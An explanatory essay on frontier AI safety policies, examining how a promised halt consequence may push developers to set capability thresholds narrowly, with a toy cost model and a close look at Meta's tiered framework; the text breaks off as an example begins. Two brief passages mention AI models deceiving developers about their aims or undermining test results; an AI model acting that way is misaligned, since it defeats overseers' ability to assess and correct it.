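# How binary halt consequences push AI capability thresholds toward extreme outcomes

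## Capability thresholds and what happens when a model crosses one

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, defined in advance, at which an AI developer says it will act. Companies that build the most capable models publish these thresholds in documents usually called frontier AI safety policies or frameworks. Most of these documents cover help with biological and chemical weapons, attacks on computer systems, and the automation of AI research. For each danger, the company describes the ability that would concern it and a consequence, which is the action it will take once a model has that ability.

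Some companies promise stricter protections around a model that crosses a threshold, others promise to keep it from the public, and several promise to stop developing it. People who study these policies disagree about whether the promised consequence influences where a company sets the threshold. Some argue that a company that has promised to stop will define the threshold so narrowly that only a near-certain catastrophe would meet it, while a company that has promised added safeguards can act earlier. Others prefer a high threshold with a firm stop, or think that companies should not write their own rules.

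METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced the idea of these policies in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. OpenAI followed later that year and Google DeepMind in 2024. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Companies began publishing these policies voluntarily, but a few jurisdictions now require large developers to do so.

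### The if-then commitment

*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes the form that most of the policies share: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or further development if it needs time to prepare them. Karnofsky helped develop the idea in 2023 and is married to the president of Anthropic, so this is an insider's account.

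The main reason to fix X and Y before any model has reached X is that a dangerous ability could appear quickly, while the protections against it take a long time to build. A developer has to make the model refuse harmful requests even when users try to trick it. It also has to guard the model's weights (the numerical parameters that make it up) against theft, because a thief can strip the refusals out. Anthropic reported that several of its teams had to hire heavily to have a reasonable chance of being ready for its next level. A written threshold gives such teams something to plan towards and gives test designers a definite question to answer.

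Conditional promises are also easier to agree on politically, because someone who expects dangerous models within a year can sign the same promise as someone who expects them never to arrive. The first expects the promise to bring important protections soon, and the second expects it to require little more than running some tests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, makes a similar case in economic terms, arguing that a fixed trigger keeps developers from paying for safeguards too early or adding them too late.

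Setting capability thresholds in advance also involves guesswork. Karnofsky concedes that the tests and safeguards of 2024 might look ill-conceived after a year or two of learning. He also concedes that nobody should expect voluntary promises alone to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities.

### The parts of a threshold rule

A complete threshold rule specifies a capability level, a test that detects it, a consequence, and a condition for resuming whatever the consequence interrupted. Policies differ on each of these parts, and a rule that looks strict in one part can be loose in another.

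Karnofsky's example of a capability level is a model whose interactive advice could give a malicious person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The footnotes define this roughly as a chance above 10 per cent for someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. Company thresholds tend to be less numerical. OpenAI's "High" level for biology and chemistry is "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to a novice trying to create a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy referred to significantly helping people with basic technical backgrounds. Both thresholds measure uplift, which is how much better a person can do a harmful task with the model than with the tools they would otherwise have. Whether a model crosses such a threshold therefore depends a good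 deal on how much help counts as "meaningful" and which year's tools are used for comparison.

Nobody can run the experiment that would settle whether a model has crossed a weapons threshold, in which one group of amateurs would try to build and release a weapon with the model's help and another group would try without it. Researchers can approximate this with laboratory work on a harmless substitute, but that is slow and expensive. Far more often, they give the model questions that are easier than the real task. A capable model may fail these tests because the testers prompted it badly or denied it useful tools, and a less capable one may pass because it memorised similar questions during training. To allow for error, some developers set a lower, early-warning threshold that a model should reach before the dangerous one, and act when a model reaches it. Google DeepMind, for example, uses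 "alert thresholds".

Poor results on the easier tests support what safety researchers call an inability argument, which is that a model is safe because it lacks the capability to cause the harm. A model that cannot answer hard questions about biology is unlikely to guide a novice through making a weapon, even if its safeguards are weak. Once the model crosses the threshold, it no longer lacks the capability, so the developer has to argue from the strength of its safeguards instead.

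In practice the argument can fail sooner, because tests can probably never rule out a capability completely. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that in 2025 several developers announced that new models had triggered early warnings, or that they could not rule out that the models had crossed a threshold. Those developers applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution.

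The condition for resuming gets the least attention of any part of these commitments. Its wording varies widely, and none of the three examples here includes a date. Anthropic committed in version 2.2 to pause training until it had put the required security standard in place and established that it was sufficient. Microsoft will wait until mitigation practices "evolve to meet the risk". OpenAI, at its "Critical" level, halts development until it has "specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard". This could be read as requiring only a written standard, although OpenAI separately requires actual safeguards during the development of any such model.

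### Four consequences

The consequences in published policies fall into four broad types, which differ in how much they interrupt.

| Consequence | Example | Does development continue? |
|---|---|---|
| Closer testing | Anthropic (version 2.2) runs a comprehensive assessment when a model is notably more capable than the last one it fully assessed, or after six months of accumulated improvements | Yes |
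| Added safeguards | OpenAI requires security controls during development, and robust safeguards before release, for a model at its "High" level | Yes |
| No release | Meta (2025) withholds a model that gives significant uplift towards a catastrophic scenario, while it works to bring the risk down | Yes |
| No further development | OpenAI stops work at its "Critical" level until it has specified adequate safeguards | No |

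Withholding a model and halting its development guard against different dangers. Withholding a model keeps strangers from misusing it through a public service, but somebody may still steal the weights. METR adds that some problems, such as a model that deceives its developers about its aims, can only be found and dealt with during training. Under its rule, G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, restricts deployment if it cannot reach the necessary level of protection against misuse. If it cannot reach the necessary level of security, it pauses further development of the model's capabilities, and only this pause is a "halt" in the strict sense.

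Safeguards can also tighten by degrees. G42 has four safeguard levels, ranging from basic measures to protections meant to withstand state-backed attackers. Development continues as these safeguards tighten, whereas under a binary halt consequence it either continues as before or stops.

Hardly any company has written a purely binary rule. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, for example, allowed several steps before a stop. If a model needed stronger safeguards than the company had ready, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy could approve interim measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking certain answers or moving the weights to an isolated network. If those failed, Anthropic would replace the model with a weaker one or, if the problem was security, delete the weights. It would also pause the training of any comparable model until the security standard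 was met. Meta's 2025 framework comes closer to a binary rule, but even when a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, Meta stops only if it cannot mitigate the risk.

The two kinds of rule can still have the same effect in practice. A promise to halt unless safeguards are ready works as a binary halt when nobody knows how to build those safeguards, because reaching the capability is then enough to stop the project. OpenAI's "Critical" level seems to be an example, since the wording implies that OpenAI had not yet specified what would satisfy it.

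### Two thresholds in sequence

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes two thresholds, which the Forum's members apply one after the other, rather than the single threshold discussed so far.

An "enabling capability threshold" comes first. A model crosses it when it has abilities that could make extreme harm possible if the developer released it without further protection. The Forum's example, taken from Meta, is PhD-level proficiency in biology, in a scenario where someone is developing a biological weapon. When a model crosses this threshold, the developer should assess the risk more rigorously and perhaps strengthen its safeguards, but the crossing alone does not make the model unacceptable.

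The developer then decides whether to go ahead by applying an "acceptable development or deployment threshold" to the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. That decision depends on the model's abilities, how well the safeguards are likely to work, how resilient society is to the harm in question, and how the developer plans to release the model. Meta, for instance, assesses a model for its intended setting. A model that passes as a closed service might fail as an open release, where anyone can download the weights and remove the safeguards.

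In this structure, a developer refuses to proceed only at the second threshold, so it can set the first one low and commit to little more than extra testing and protection. If a developer ties a halt directly to a capability, it merges the two questions and must decide in advance that no safeguard will be good enough.

The second threshold is harder to write down, partly because developers have not agreed on what to compare a model with. One option is a fixed baseline, such as the world of 2023, which Anthropic used for its initial assessment of risk before safeguards. This keeps the standard steady, but it could hold a careful company back while others proceed with weaker protections. The alternative is to count only the risk a model adds to what is already available, as Meta does when it looks for "net new" outcomes. The Frontier Model Forum warns that this can lead to "risk creep", in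 which many models each add a little risk but none crosses the threshold alone. OpenAI's policy includes a limited version of the second approach. The company may relax its requirements if a rival has released a similar model without comparable safeguards, provided it confirms that this does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, says so publicly, and stays more protective than the rival. Under rules like these, a competitor's conduct can change the effective threshold even if the written policy stays the same.

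### What companies have promised

The broadest promise is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies signed on 21 May 2024, the opening day of an AI summit in Seoul. The signatories included Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and China's Zhipu.ai (full list in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, 2024), and four more companies joined later. They agreed to publish thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and to continue with a model only if they judged that residual risk would stay below those thresholds. In the extreme, they agreed not to "develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation could keep the risk below the thresholds, according to AGORA's archived copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

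The companies were to set the thresholds themselves, with input from governments and other trusted parties "as appropriate". Most of the sixteen had not yet published a framework, so they accepted the consequence before they had written down the level that would trigger it.

METR compared twelve company policies in December 2025 and found conditions for halting deployment in nine and conditions for halting development in eight. The policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42 have both. METR found only a deployment condition in those of Amazon, xAI and the South Korean company Naver, and only a development condition in those of the chipmaker NVIDIA and the coding start-up Magic. The policy of Cohere, which sells models to businesses, has neither.

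The count groups together policies with very different wording. Microsoft says it will pause both development and deployment if it identifies a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate. NVIDIA mentions "mechanisms to pause development when necessary" but doesn't define when a pause is necessary. The third version of Google DeepMind's framework describes when a risk is acceptable for further development, leaving the reader to infer that development would otherwise halt. The 2024 version was more direct about putting work on hold, though it offered extra precautions, such as more precise early-warning tests, as an alternative. xAI sets the most exact conditions for deployment. A model must answer fewer than one in twenty restricted questions on biology and chemistry, and must be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. Anyone with the test results can check those figures, but a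 model that gave dishonest answers in 49 per cent of cases would still meet the second condition.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) is more critical of the policies as a whole. It scored twelve frameworks and found their commitments so vague that it was hard to predict what a company would decide, or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its word. A company that adopted every leading practice its peers already use would score 54 per cent, three times the median.

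METR's figures also describe the policies as they stood at the end of 2025. For example, they are based on version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic replaced with version 3.0 in February 2026. METR's *Published company policies* now lists version 3.4.

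## The argument that a halt pushes thresholds upward

Suppose a developer has promised to stop work on a model once it crosses a threshold. If it stops work on a model that does not pose the danger, it loses months of work and a good deal of revenue while its rivals move ahead. If it continues work on a dangerous model, much of the damage falls on other people, and with luck there is no damage at all. The developer therefore has a strong reason to demand near-certainty before it stops. Because it can foresee this when it writes its policy, it also has a reason to define the threshold so that only a near-certain catastrophe would meet it.

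This pressure can arise even when everyone acts in good faith. Safety staff may also want strong evidence before a halt, because they may sincerely believe that a mistaken one would give the lead to a less careful company, or that nobody would take their next warning seriously.

Waiting for that evidence is risky because a binary halt consequence prescribes no action in the meantime, so the developer may not have started on any protections by the time the danger is clear. A developer that responds to a crossing by adding safeguards loses much less if it turns out to be wrong, so it can act on weaker evidence.

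### Where the argument comes from

Economists made a version of this argument about criminal penalties long before AI companies wrote thresholds. *Reasonable Doubt and the Optimal Magnitude of Fines* (Andreoni, 1991) showed that if courts convict only when guilt is beyond reasonable doubt, the probability of conviction falls as the penalty rises, so maximal penalties for everything may encourage crime. In earlier models of law enforcement, the size of a fine and the chance of imposing it were separate choices, so a government could save money by catching few offenders and fining them as heavily as possible. Andreoni concluded that fines should rise with the severity of the offence. A policy that answered every threshold crossing with a halt would resemble the uniform maximal fine.

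There is some historical evidence for the effect. *How Punishment Severity Affects Jury Verdicts* (Bindler and Hjalmarsson, 2018) examines the records of London's Old Bailey court from 1772 to 1871. During that century England abolished the death penalty for one offence after another, and the American Revolution temporarily stopped the transportation of convicts overseas. Juries became more likely to convict when the punishment was milder, and the effect was large and permanent. Jurors were supposed to decide whether the facts proved guilt, and "the punishment at stake is not part of these facts", as Bindler remarked in an American Economic Association article about the study.

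Uncertainty seems to matter as well. *The Impact of Fine Size and Uncertainty on Punishment and Deterrence* (Feess, Schramm and Wohlschlegel, 2014) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants acting as judges saw an unreliable signal of whether someone had stolen. They were less likely to punish a supposed wrongdoer when the fine was high and the signal was poor, and they cared far more about punishing an innocent person than about letting a guilty one go. A developer facing a halt is in a similar position, because tests for dangerous capabilities also give unreliable signals. The pressure on a developer is probably stronger, since it is judging its own product, while a juror has no stake in the defendant's business.

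In AI, the clearest statement of the argument is in Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a post defending Anthropic's decision to drop its commitment to pause. Karnofsky says the commitment had put "distortive pressure" on the company's assessment of risk. Williams and Freund, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, restate the point in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026). They write that reaching a higher capability threshold would have triggered very expensive measures or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached it. Karnofsky led the revision and therefore had an interest in justifying it. Williams and Freund had no such interest, and their first reaction to the new policy was rather negative, but they were mostly reporting Anthropic's reasoning, so their account is not independent evidence that the pressure existed.

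Many experts share the more general suspicion that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked 166 experts how far they agreed with 98 statements, on a scale from −2 to 2, and this one had the second-highest average, 1.54. But the statement was only that such influence is possible, which is easy to agree with, and it covered thresholds of every kind, whether or not they led to a halt.

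### Three points of pressure

The cost of a halt can influence a developer when it writes the threshold, when someone must declare that a model has crossed it, and when the developer revises its policy.

The people who write a threshold usually have some idea of what the next few models will be able to do. If crossing it means stopping, they can place it well beyond those models, leave the important words undefined, or add conditions. Pressure on the wording is the easiest kind for outsiders to look for, because the wording is public. It is still hard to prove, since companies seldom publish the drafts they rejected or explain how they chose a level. Karnofsky (2024) noted in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* that every company proposal up to then had been published without an explanation of the method behind it.

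Even a low threshold has little effect if nobody is willing to declare it crossed. Testers decide how hard to try to draw out a model's best performance, what score counts as a pass, and whether an ambiguous result calls for action or another test. A developer can choose the convenient answer each time without anyone lying. Schuett and colleagues list this among the problems with thresholds, since companies may underestimate risks, "whether intentionally or unintentionally", to stay below them.

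Giving the developer a way out of the halt may reduce the pressure to deny that its model is capable, but it can also create pressure to play down how much risk the model adds. Anthropic's earlier policy had an escape clause that allowed weaker safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund argue that relying on this clause would have created an incentive to claim that the model added little to the existing risk, even if it added a lot.

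A company can also rewrite a voluntary policy without changing the threshold, and the temptation grows as its models approach the threshold and what it would lose by stopping becomes concrete. The first version of Anthropic's policy allowed looser restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version also allowed them if any competitor was on track to pass a threshold without equivalent protections, which made a halt less likely wherever the thresholds were set.

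The power to revise a policy also weakens the argument that a halt leads to narrow thresholds. In the comments under the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic objects that a company has not committed to pausing if it "can simply change the commitment any time". If that is right, a company that expects to rewrite its rule has little reason to word the threshold narrowly. It can publish a low threshold with a firm halt, take the credit, and change the rule when a model gets close. The pressure to word thresholds narrowly should therefore be greatest where a company expects to keep its promise or to face serious consequences for breaking it. A strict-looking policy is also weak evidence that a company has resisted this pressure, because the company may not have felt any yet.

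### How added conditions narrow a threshold

A developer can make a threshold very hard to cross without naming an extreme capability, by requiring several conditions to all hold. Policies and proposals include conditions that the model helps with an attack "end-to-end", that it "uniquely" enables the harm, that the harm is "net new", and that the risk "cannot be mitigated".

An end-to-end condition requires the model to guide someone through every stage, for example from designing a biological weapon to releasing it. A model that helps with only the hardest stage does not meet this condition, even though some people could manage the other stages alone. The Center for AI Policy, an American group that favours binding safety evaluations, made this objection in 2025 to Meta's framework, under which a model had to possess "all of" the enabling capabilities for a threat.

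The group also asked what "uniquely" meant. It was unclear whether Meta's model would still count if another company's model could enable the same attack, or if a small team of human experts could design the weapon. On a strict reading, two companies with equally dangerous models could each conclude that their own was not unique, and neither would have to act. The condition also becomes harder to meet as competitors catch up, although the public is no safer.

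"Net new" has a similar weakness when the developer compares its model with whatever is already available, because that comparison allows the "risk creep" the Frontier Model Forum warns about.

The condition that a risk cannot be mitigated works differently, because it applies after the developer has accepted that the model is capable of harm. It is met only if the developer concludes that no safeguard would reduce the risk enough. This is difficult to prove, and a company still trying new safeguards can truthfully say that it has not proved it. Without a deadline, the company could keep trying indefinitely.

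Suppose that a dangerous model has a 70 per cent chance of meeting each of the four conditions, and that the chances are independent. It would meet all four only 24 per cent of the time. In reality the conditions overlap, so the figure would probably be higher, but an extra condition can never make a threshold easier to cross. It also gives the testers one more thing to establish, and doubt about any single condition is enough to prevent action.

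OpenAI applies conditions at an earlier stage, when it chooses which dangers to track. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (2025), a risk should be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz (2025) criticised the last condition, which Meta had proposed first, and worried that OpenAI would wait until it was too late to deal with some dangers. The main example was persuasion, which may look like a harm that society can correct after it begins, but people whom a model has persuaded may no longer want to correct it. Mowshowitz conceded that the condition has a sensible purpose, since a harm that people can deal with once it starts needs less advance preparation.

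OpenAI's list of tracked capabilities does not fit the argument about halts well. OpenAI set five conditions for tracking a capability, even though tracking leads to added safeguards at the "High" level, well before the company would stop development. The cost of safeguards and testing may be reason enough to keep the list short.

Thresholds can also include conditions for reasons unrelated to halting. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes outcome-based thresholds, which refer to a model's role in a specified catastrophe, as an attempt to accommodate the technology's dual-use nature. Knowledge that helps someone make a weapon may also help someone else make a vaccine, and a threshold based on ability alone would catch both. Several conditions in a threshold are therefore a reason to examine it more closely, but they are not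 enough to show that they were added because of the burden of halting.

### A simple model of the costs

A small calculation with invented numbers can make the argument more precise. Nobody has measured these quantities for a real AI model.

Let p be the probability that an AI model causes a certain harm, and L the cost of that harm. Halting costs H and removes the harm entirely. Safeguards cost M and prevent a share e of the harm. The developer chooses whichever option has the lowest expected cost:

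- Carrying on as before costs pL.
- Adding safeguards costs M + (1 − e)pL, because some of the harm remains.
- Halting costs H.

If halting is the only alternative to carrying on, the developer halts when pL exceeds H, or equivalently when p exceeds H/L. If safeguards are also available, it adopts them when p exceeds M/(eL). It then halts only when p exceeds (H − M)/((1 − e)L), because only then is the remaining harm large enough to justify the extra expense of halting.

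Suppose L is 1000, H is 100, M is 5 and e is 0.8. The table gives the probability of harm at which the developer takes each step, first if it bears all of the harm and then if it bears only a fifth.

| Step | Developer bears all the harm | Developer bears a fifth of the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Halts, with no other option | 10% | 50% |
| Adopts safeguards | 0.6% | 3.1% |
| Halts, with safeguards available | 47.5% | Never |

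When the developer bears all the harm, having safeguards available lowers the first trigger from 10 per cent to 0.6 per cent and raises the last one, the halt, from 10 per cent to 47.5 per cent. The halt trigger rises because the safeguards have already removed four-fifths of the harm, so stopping can prevent only the remaining fifth but costs almost as much as before.

This higher threshold for halting is not a mistake in itself. If the probability of harm is 20 per cent, a developer that can only halt does so, at a loss of 100. With safeguards it continues, and the expected loss, including the remaining harm, is 45. At 5 per cent, a developer that can only halt does nothing and the expected harm is 50, whereas safeguards would reduce the total expected loss to 15.

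When other people bear four-fifths of the harm, a developer whose only option is to halt waits until the probability of catastrophe reaches 50 per cent. A developer with safeguards available uses them from 3.1 per cent but never chooses to halt, because the formula gives a halt threshold of 237.5 per cent and no probability can exceed 100. Counting everybody's losses, having safeguards available produces a better result than having only the option to halt when the probability is between 3.1 and 50 per cent, but a worse one above that. At 90 per cent, the developer with only the option to halt stops, at a total cost of 100, whereas the developer with safeguards continues, at an expected total cost of 185. Above 50 per cent, a developer with safeguards would stop only if a binding promise or an outside authority made it do so.

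These results also depend on how much of the harm the safeguards prevent. The developer uses them only if M is less than eH, so with these numbers they must prevent more than 5 per cent of the harm. If they prevent less, the developer chooses only between halting and carrying on. If they prevent more than about 90 per cent, even a developer that bears all the harm never halts.

A developer that overestimates its safeguards may halt too late. Suppose it believes they prevent 80 per cent of the harm when they prevent only 40 per cent. It should halt at about 16 per cent, but it will wait until 47.5 per cent. A graded rule therefore gives a developer less reason to understate what its model can do but more reason to overstate how well its safeguards work.

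Assuming that a halt removes the harm overstates the benefit of halting. If competitors would cause half of the harm anyway, stopping prevents only half as much, and the threshold for the lone halt rises from 10 to 20 per cent, even for a developer that counts everyone's losses. The calculation also treats p as known, but a developer has to estimate it from poor tests and write its threshold before running them.

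Doctors have used the same reasoning for decades. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) builds on Pauker and Kassirer's model of how probable a disease must be before a doctor should start treatment. In one version, the threshold is the harm of the treatment divided by the product of its effectiveness and the damage the disease would do, the same form as M/(eL). The paper then multiplies this by a weight for how much the patient minds the harm of the treatment compared with the harm of the disease. A weight of five raises the threshold fivefold, the same increase as for a developer that bears a fifth of the harm. A patient is entitled to that weighting because the same person suffers from the treatment or from the disease, whereas a developer that halts bears much of the cost itself and mostly protects other people.

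The medical model also shows how a middle option changes the threshold for action. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (2023) explains that when a further test for tuberculosis is available, the single treatment threshold becomes two. At the lower one the doctor orders the test, and at the higher one the doctor treats the patient without waiting for it. A safeguard provides protection rather than information, but like a test, it gives the decision-maker a less drastic step to take first.

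OpenAI's policy likewise requires safeguards at "High" and a halt only at "Critical". *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* criticises this because the halt comes after a model has passed the "Critical" threshold. Such a model could exist for some time during development before anyone detected its capabilities. The assessment recommends a credible plan for pausing before those capabilities appear.

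### Proportion and distortion

The main objection to the argument is that a severe response should require strong evidence. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* (2023) gives two examples. Doctors may treat a patient for malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly. Before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion, they want to be nearly 100 per cent certain that it is cancer, because the treatment is toxic. Few people would say that the toxicity has distorted the doctors' judgement.

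Karnofsky reached a similar conclusion about AI in 2024, arguing that a capability should trigger a burdensome response only if the damage prevented outweighs the burden, which includes delaying useful applications of AI. He calls this "a high bar" and looked for threats with a real chance of doing more than $100 billion of damage, or a substantial chance of doing more than $10 billion. Some dangers fall short of this bar because society would adapt. For example, if criminals began using AI for large-scale fraud, banks would probably spend more on detection before the losses became catastrophic. But a developer can adopt quick, cheap protections as soon as a risk seems "even somewhat plausible".

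The same danger can therefore justify one response but not another. Karnofsky suggests that some catastrophic risks might be serious enough to justify tighter security around a company's private model, but not serious enough to justify giving up the benefits of publishing a model's weights.

A high bar may also have sources other than commercial interest. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) considers a project under government control, which would have no rival companies to consider when setting its "pause thresholds". It still proposes tying the thresholds for intolerable risk to very demanding tests, such as whether a model can walk an amateur through the whole process of designing and deploying a biological weapon. This is suggestive, but the proposal takes the idea of "limit evals", the hardest tests anyone could practically run, from earlier work, and Karnofsky had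 used almost the same example. The high bar may reflect that work more than an independent judgement about where a halt belongs.

A high threshold is proportionate if it follows from the consequences for everyone affected, and distorted if it is high because other people bear the harm or because the developer reads the evidence differently when it dislikes the consequence. In the calculation above, halting at 10 per cent without safeguards and at 47.5 per cent with them are both proportionate. A developer that bears a fifth of the harm would halt at 50 per cent without safeguards and never with them. Both of those results are distorted, even if the developer estimates every probability honestly.

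A high threshold could come from either source, so its height is little help in telling which. It might help if developers reported how likely they think the harm is separately from whether they consider the threshold crossed. A developer acting in proportion could report a 30 per cent chance of catastrophe and explain why it was adding safeguards rather than stopping. If the estimate itself fell whenever a halt depended on it, that would be distortion. The Old Bailey verdicts show why the two need separating, because a juror who demanded more certainty before sending someone to the gallows may have broken the rules of the court but could have judged the probability of guilt exactly as before.

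It also helps to look at what the developer does before it reaches the halt threshold. The cost of stopping explains why a company would wait for strong evidence before it stops, but not why it would fail to take cheap precautions earlier. If useful safeguards exist and the policy contains only a distant halt, the policy is hard to defend as proportionate.

Each condition attached to a threshold can be examined in the same way, by asking whether meeting it makes the harm more likely or more severe, or a halt more useful. There is some justification for "uniquely", because stopping one model achieves less if another can do the same damage. Requiring every enabling capability is harder to defend when the model supplies the one step an attacker lacks, because the probability of harm may already be high.

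The most direct test would compare a company's threshold with one chosen by people who count all the harm and have no revenue at stake. No agreed threshold currently exists for that comparison. Schuett and colleagues found that the experts disagreed more about whether capability thresholds should decide a pause than about almost any other statement in the survey, and 22 per cent neither agreed nor disagreed.

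The sectors also differed on whether capability thresholds should derive from a level of unacceptable risk, as a proportionate threshold would. Participants from outside the private sector tended to agree, averaging 0.70, while those from the private sector were close to neutral, averaging −0.08. Commercial interests could explain this difference, but only about a fifth of the participants worked in the private sector, and some of them may have doubted that anyone can estimate the risk well enough.

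## The case for a firm halt at a high threshold

A company could accept that the cost of a halt pushes its threshold upward and still think the high threshold is right. On this view, halting is so expensive that a company should do it only for a model that would be decisive in causing a catastrophe, and use milder measures for anything less dangerous. Version 1.1 of Meta's Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) follows this approach. Meta did not write the framework as a reply to the argument about distorted thresholds, but it gave its own reasons for a high bar and explained how it would decide whether a model had reached that bar.

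### From catastrophes to tests

Most developers start with an ability and consider what harm it could do, whereas Meta starts with the harm. In its issue brief on thresholds, the Frontier Model Forum compares this outcome-based approach with three others. A compute threshold is based on the computing power used to train a model, which is easy to measure, but a small, efficient model may be dangerous and a large one harmless. A risk threshold limits the probability and severity of harm, as aviation regulators do when they set an acceptable rate of catastrophic failure per flight hour, but AI has no comparable record of failures from which to estimate such a rate. A capability threshold is more practical, though it can miss how people will use a model.

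Meta lists six catastrophic outcomes, three involving cyberattacks and three involving chemical or biological weapons. For each outcome, Meta's staff and outside experts write one or more threat scenarios, which describe how a certain kind of attacker would use a model. Each scenario covers an essential part of the route to the catastrophe, but not necessarily all of it. The staff and experts then list the enabling capabilities, the abilities a model would need for the scenario, and design tests for them.

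In one of the cyber outcomes, for example, a model automatically finds and exploits critical flaws in popular software before defenders can patch them. In the matching scenario, the flaws would take a team of human experts a month or more to find, and the model finds them quickly or for much less than the black-market price. The enabling capability is reliably finding and exploiting flaws in large, real programs.

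Meta first tests whether an early version of the model has sufficient enabling capabilities. If it does not, training continues; if it does, Meta runs further tests to establish whether the model could enable the scenario. Meta also compares the model with a "reference class" of similar models, which may lead to an uplift study, in which one group attempts a task with the model and a control group attempts it without the model. None of these tests has a fixed pass mark. Experts discuss the evidence, and senior decision-makers approve the final assessment of uplift.

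An outcome must meet four criteria to be on the list:

- **Plausible:** Meta can identify a causal route to the outcome and simulate at least one scenario along it.
- **Catastrophic:** The harm would be large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible.
- **Net new:** Nobody can currently bring the outcome about with existing tools at the scale, for the cost or with the kind of attacker described.
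- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** The damage follows at once, or nobody has a feasible way to prevent it after the event.

These criteria are broader than they seem. One of the six outcomes is widespread economic damage from automated scams. Scams already exist, but they qualify because a model could run the whole operation for much less than criminals now pay. Karnofsky had placed large-scale fraud below the high bar, but Meta included it among the outcomes that could lead to a halt, so halts are not always reserved for the most extreme catastrophes.

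The plausibility criterion excludes any outcome that nobody knows how to simulate, however severe, so the list leaves out some dangers that are potentially much worse than those it includes. Version 1.1 lists no outcome in which an AI system escapes human control, and it mentions deception by a model only as something that could make test results unreliable.

### Three tiers and their consequences

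Meta sorts models into three tiers according to how much they would contribute to a threat scenario.

| Tier | When a model belongs in it | Consequence | Who has access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | It would uniquely enable at least one threat scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the planned deployment | Stop development | A small number of experts |
| High | It gives significant uplift towards a scenario but does not enable any scenario | Do not release | A core research team |
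| Moderate | It gives no significant uplift towards a scenario | Release | Depends on the kind of release |

Under Meta's definition, a model "uniquely enables" a scenario if it is an essential controlling factor in it, meaning that the scenario "would not occur without this particular model". This standard is much more demanding than significant uplift. Meta must keep a model inside the company if it makes an attack considerably easier, but must stop development only if the attack depends on the model.

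Meta's framework as a whole is not binary. Meta can keep working on a "high" model while it tries to reduce the risk, and only the "critical" tier comes close to a binary halt. The most disruptive consequence does have the narrowest trigger, as we would expect if binary halts push thresholds toward extreme outcomes, but a company that set each trigger in proportion to the disruption it causes would produce the same pattern.

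In *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, which outlines how developers set limits for biological dangers, the Frontier Model Forum also says outcome-based thresholds suit tiers, because testers can grade a model by how useful it is for achieving the outcome. Choosing an outcome-based threshold does not by itself commit a company to an all-or-nothing rule.

However, Meta's middle tier is less developed than its top one. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), a comparison of company policies, notes that Meta sets no safeguard standards to match its scenarios. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) gave Meta 10 per cent for its deployment standards, because it promises to reduce risk to "moderate levels" without defining them. They gave its commitment to halt 50 per cent, the joint highest score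 among the twelve companies. Outsiders can tell fairly well what Meta promised to do with a "critical" model, but the policy doesn't explain what would make a "high" model safe enough to release.

The security rules are also odd in that Meta promises protection against theft at the "critical" tier only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable", but attaches no such condition to the "high" tier, where the model is less dangerous.

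### After a critical finding

If a model appears to uniquely enable a scenario, Meta pauses development and investigates. It tries to reduce the risk to moderate levels and looks for other barriers that would still prevent the catastrophe. If it finds such barriers, it adds new threat scenarios to the framework and tests the model again, and the model can then move down to the "high" tier. If it finds none, it keeps looking for mitigations and does not resume development until it has identified adequate ones.

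This procedure is sensible because a scenario covers only part of the route to a catastrophe, so a model can complete the scenario while the catastrophe remains out of reach. For instance, a model might teach a small group to carry out difficult laboratory work, but the group might still be unable to produce a weapon on any scale. A pause gives Meta time to find out whether the catastrophe is within reach, and Meta can pause on weaker evidence than it would need to stop indefinitely.

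Meta would be rewriting its threshold just when obeying it had become a burden. A company that wants to resume work has a reason to find another barrier, and Meta sets no minimum for how strong or lasting that barrier must be. It involves outside experts only "where relevant". Later models would also have to overcome the additional barrier before they counted as "critical".

Reclassification lets Meta resume developing the model, but Meta still cannot release a "high" model to the public until it has reduced the risk to moderate levels. If the remaining barrier later disappeared, the main danger would come from theft of the weights or from misuse inside the company.

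### Three imagined models

Suppose that Meta tests three models against the software scenario described above.

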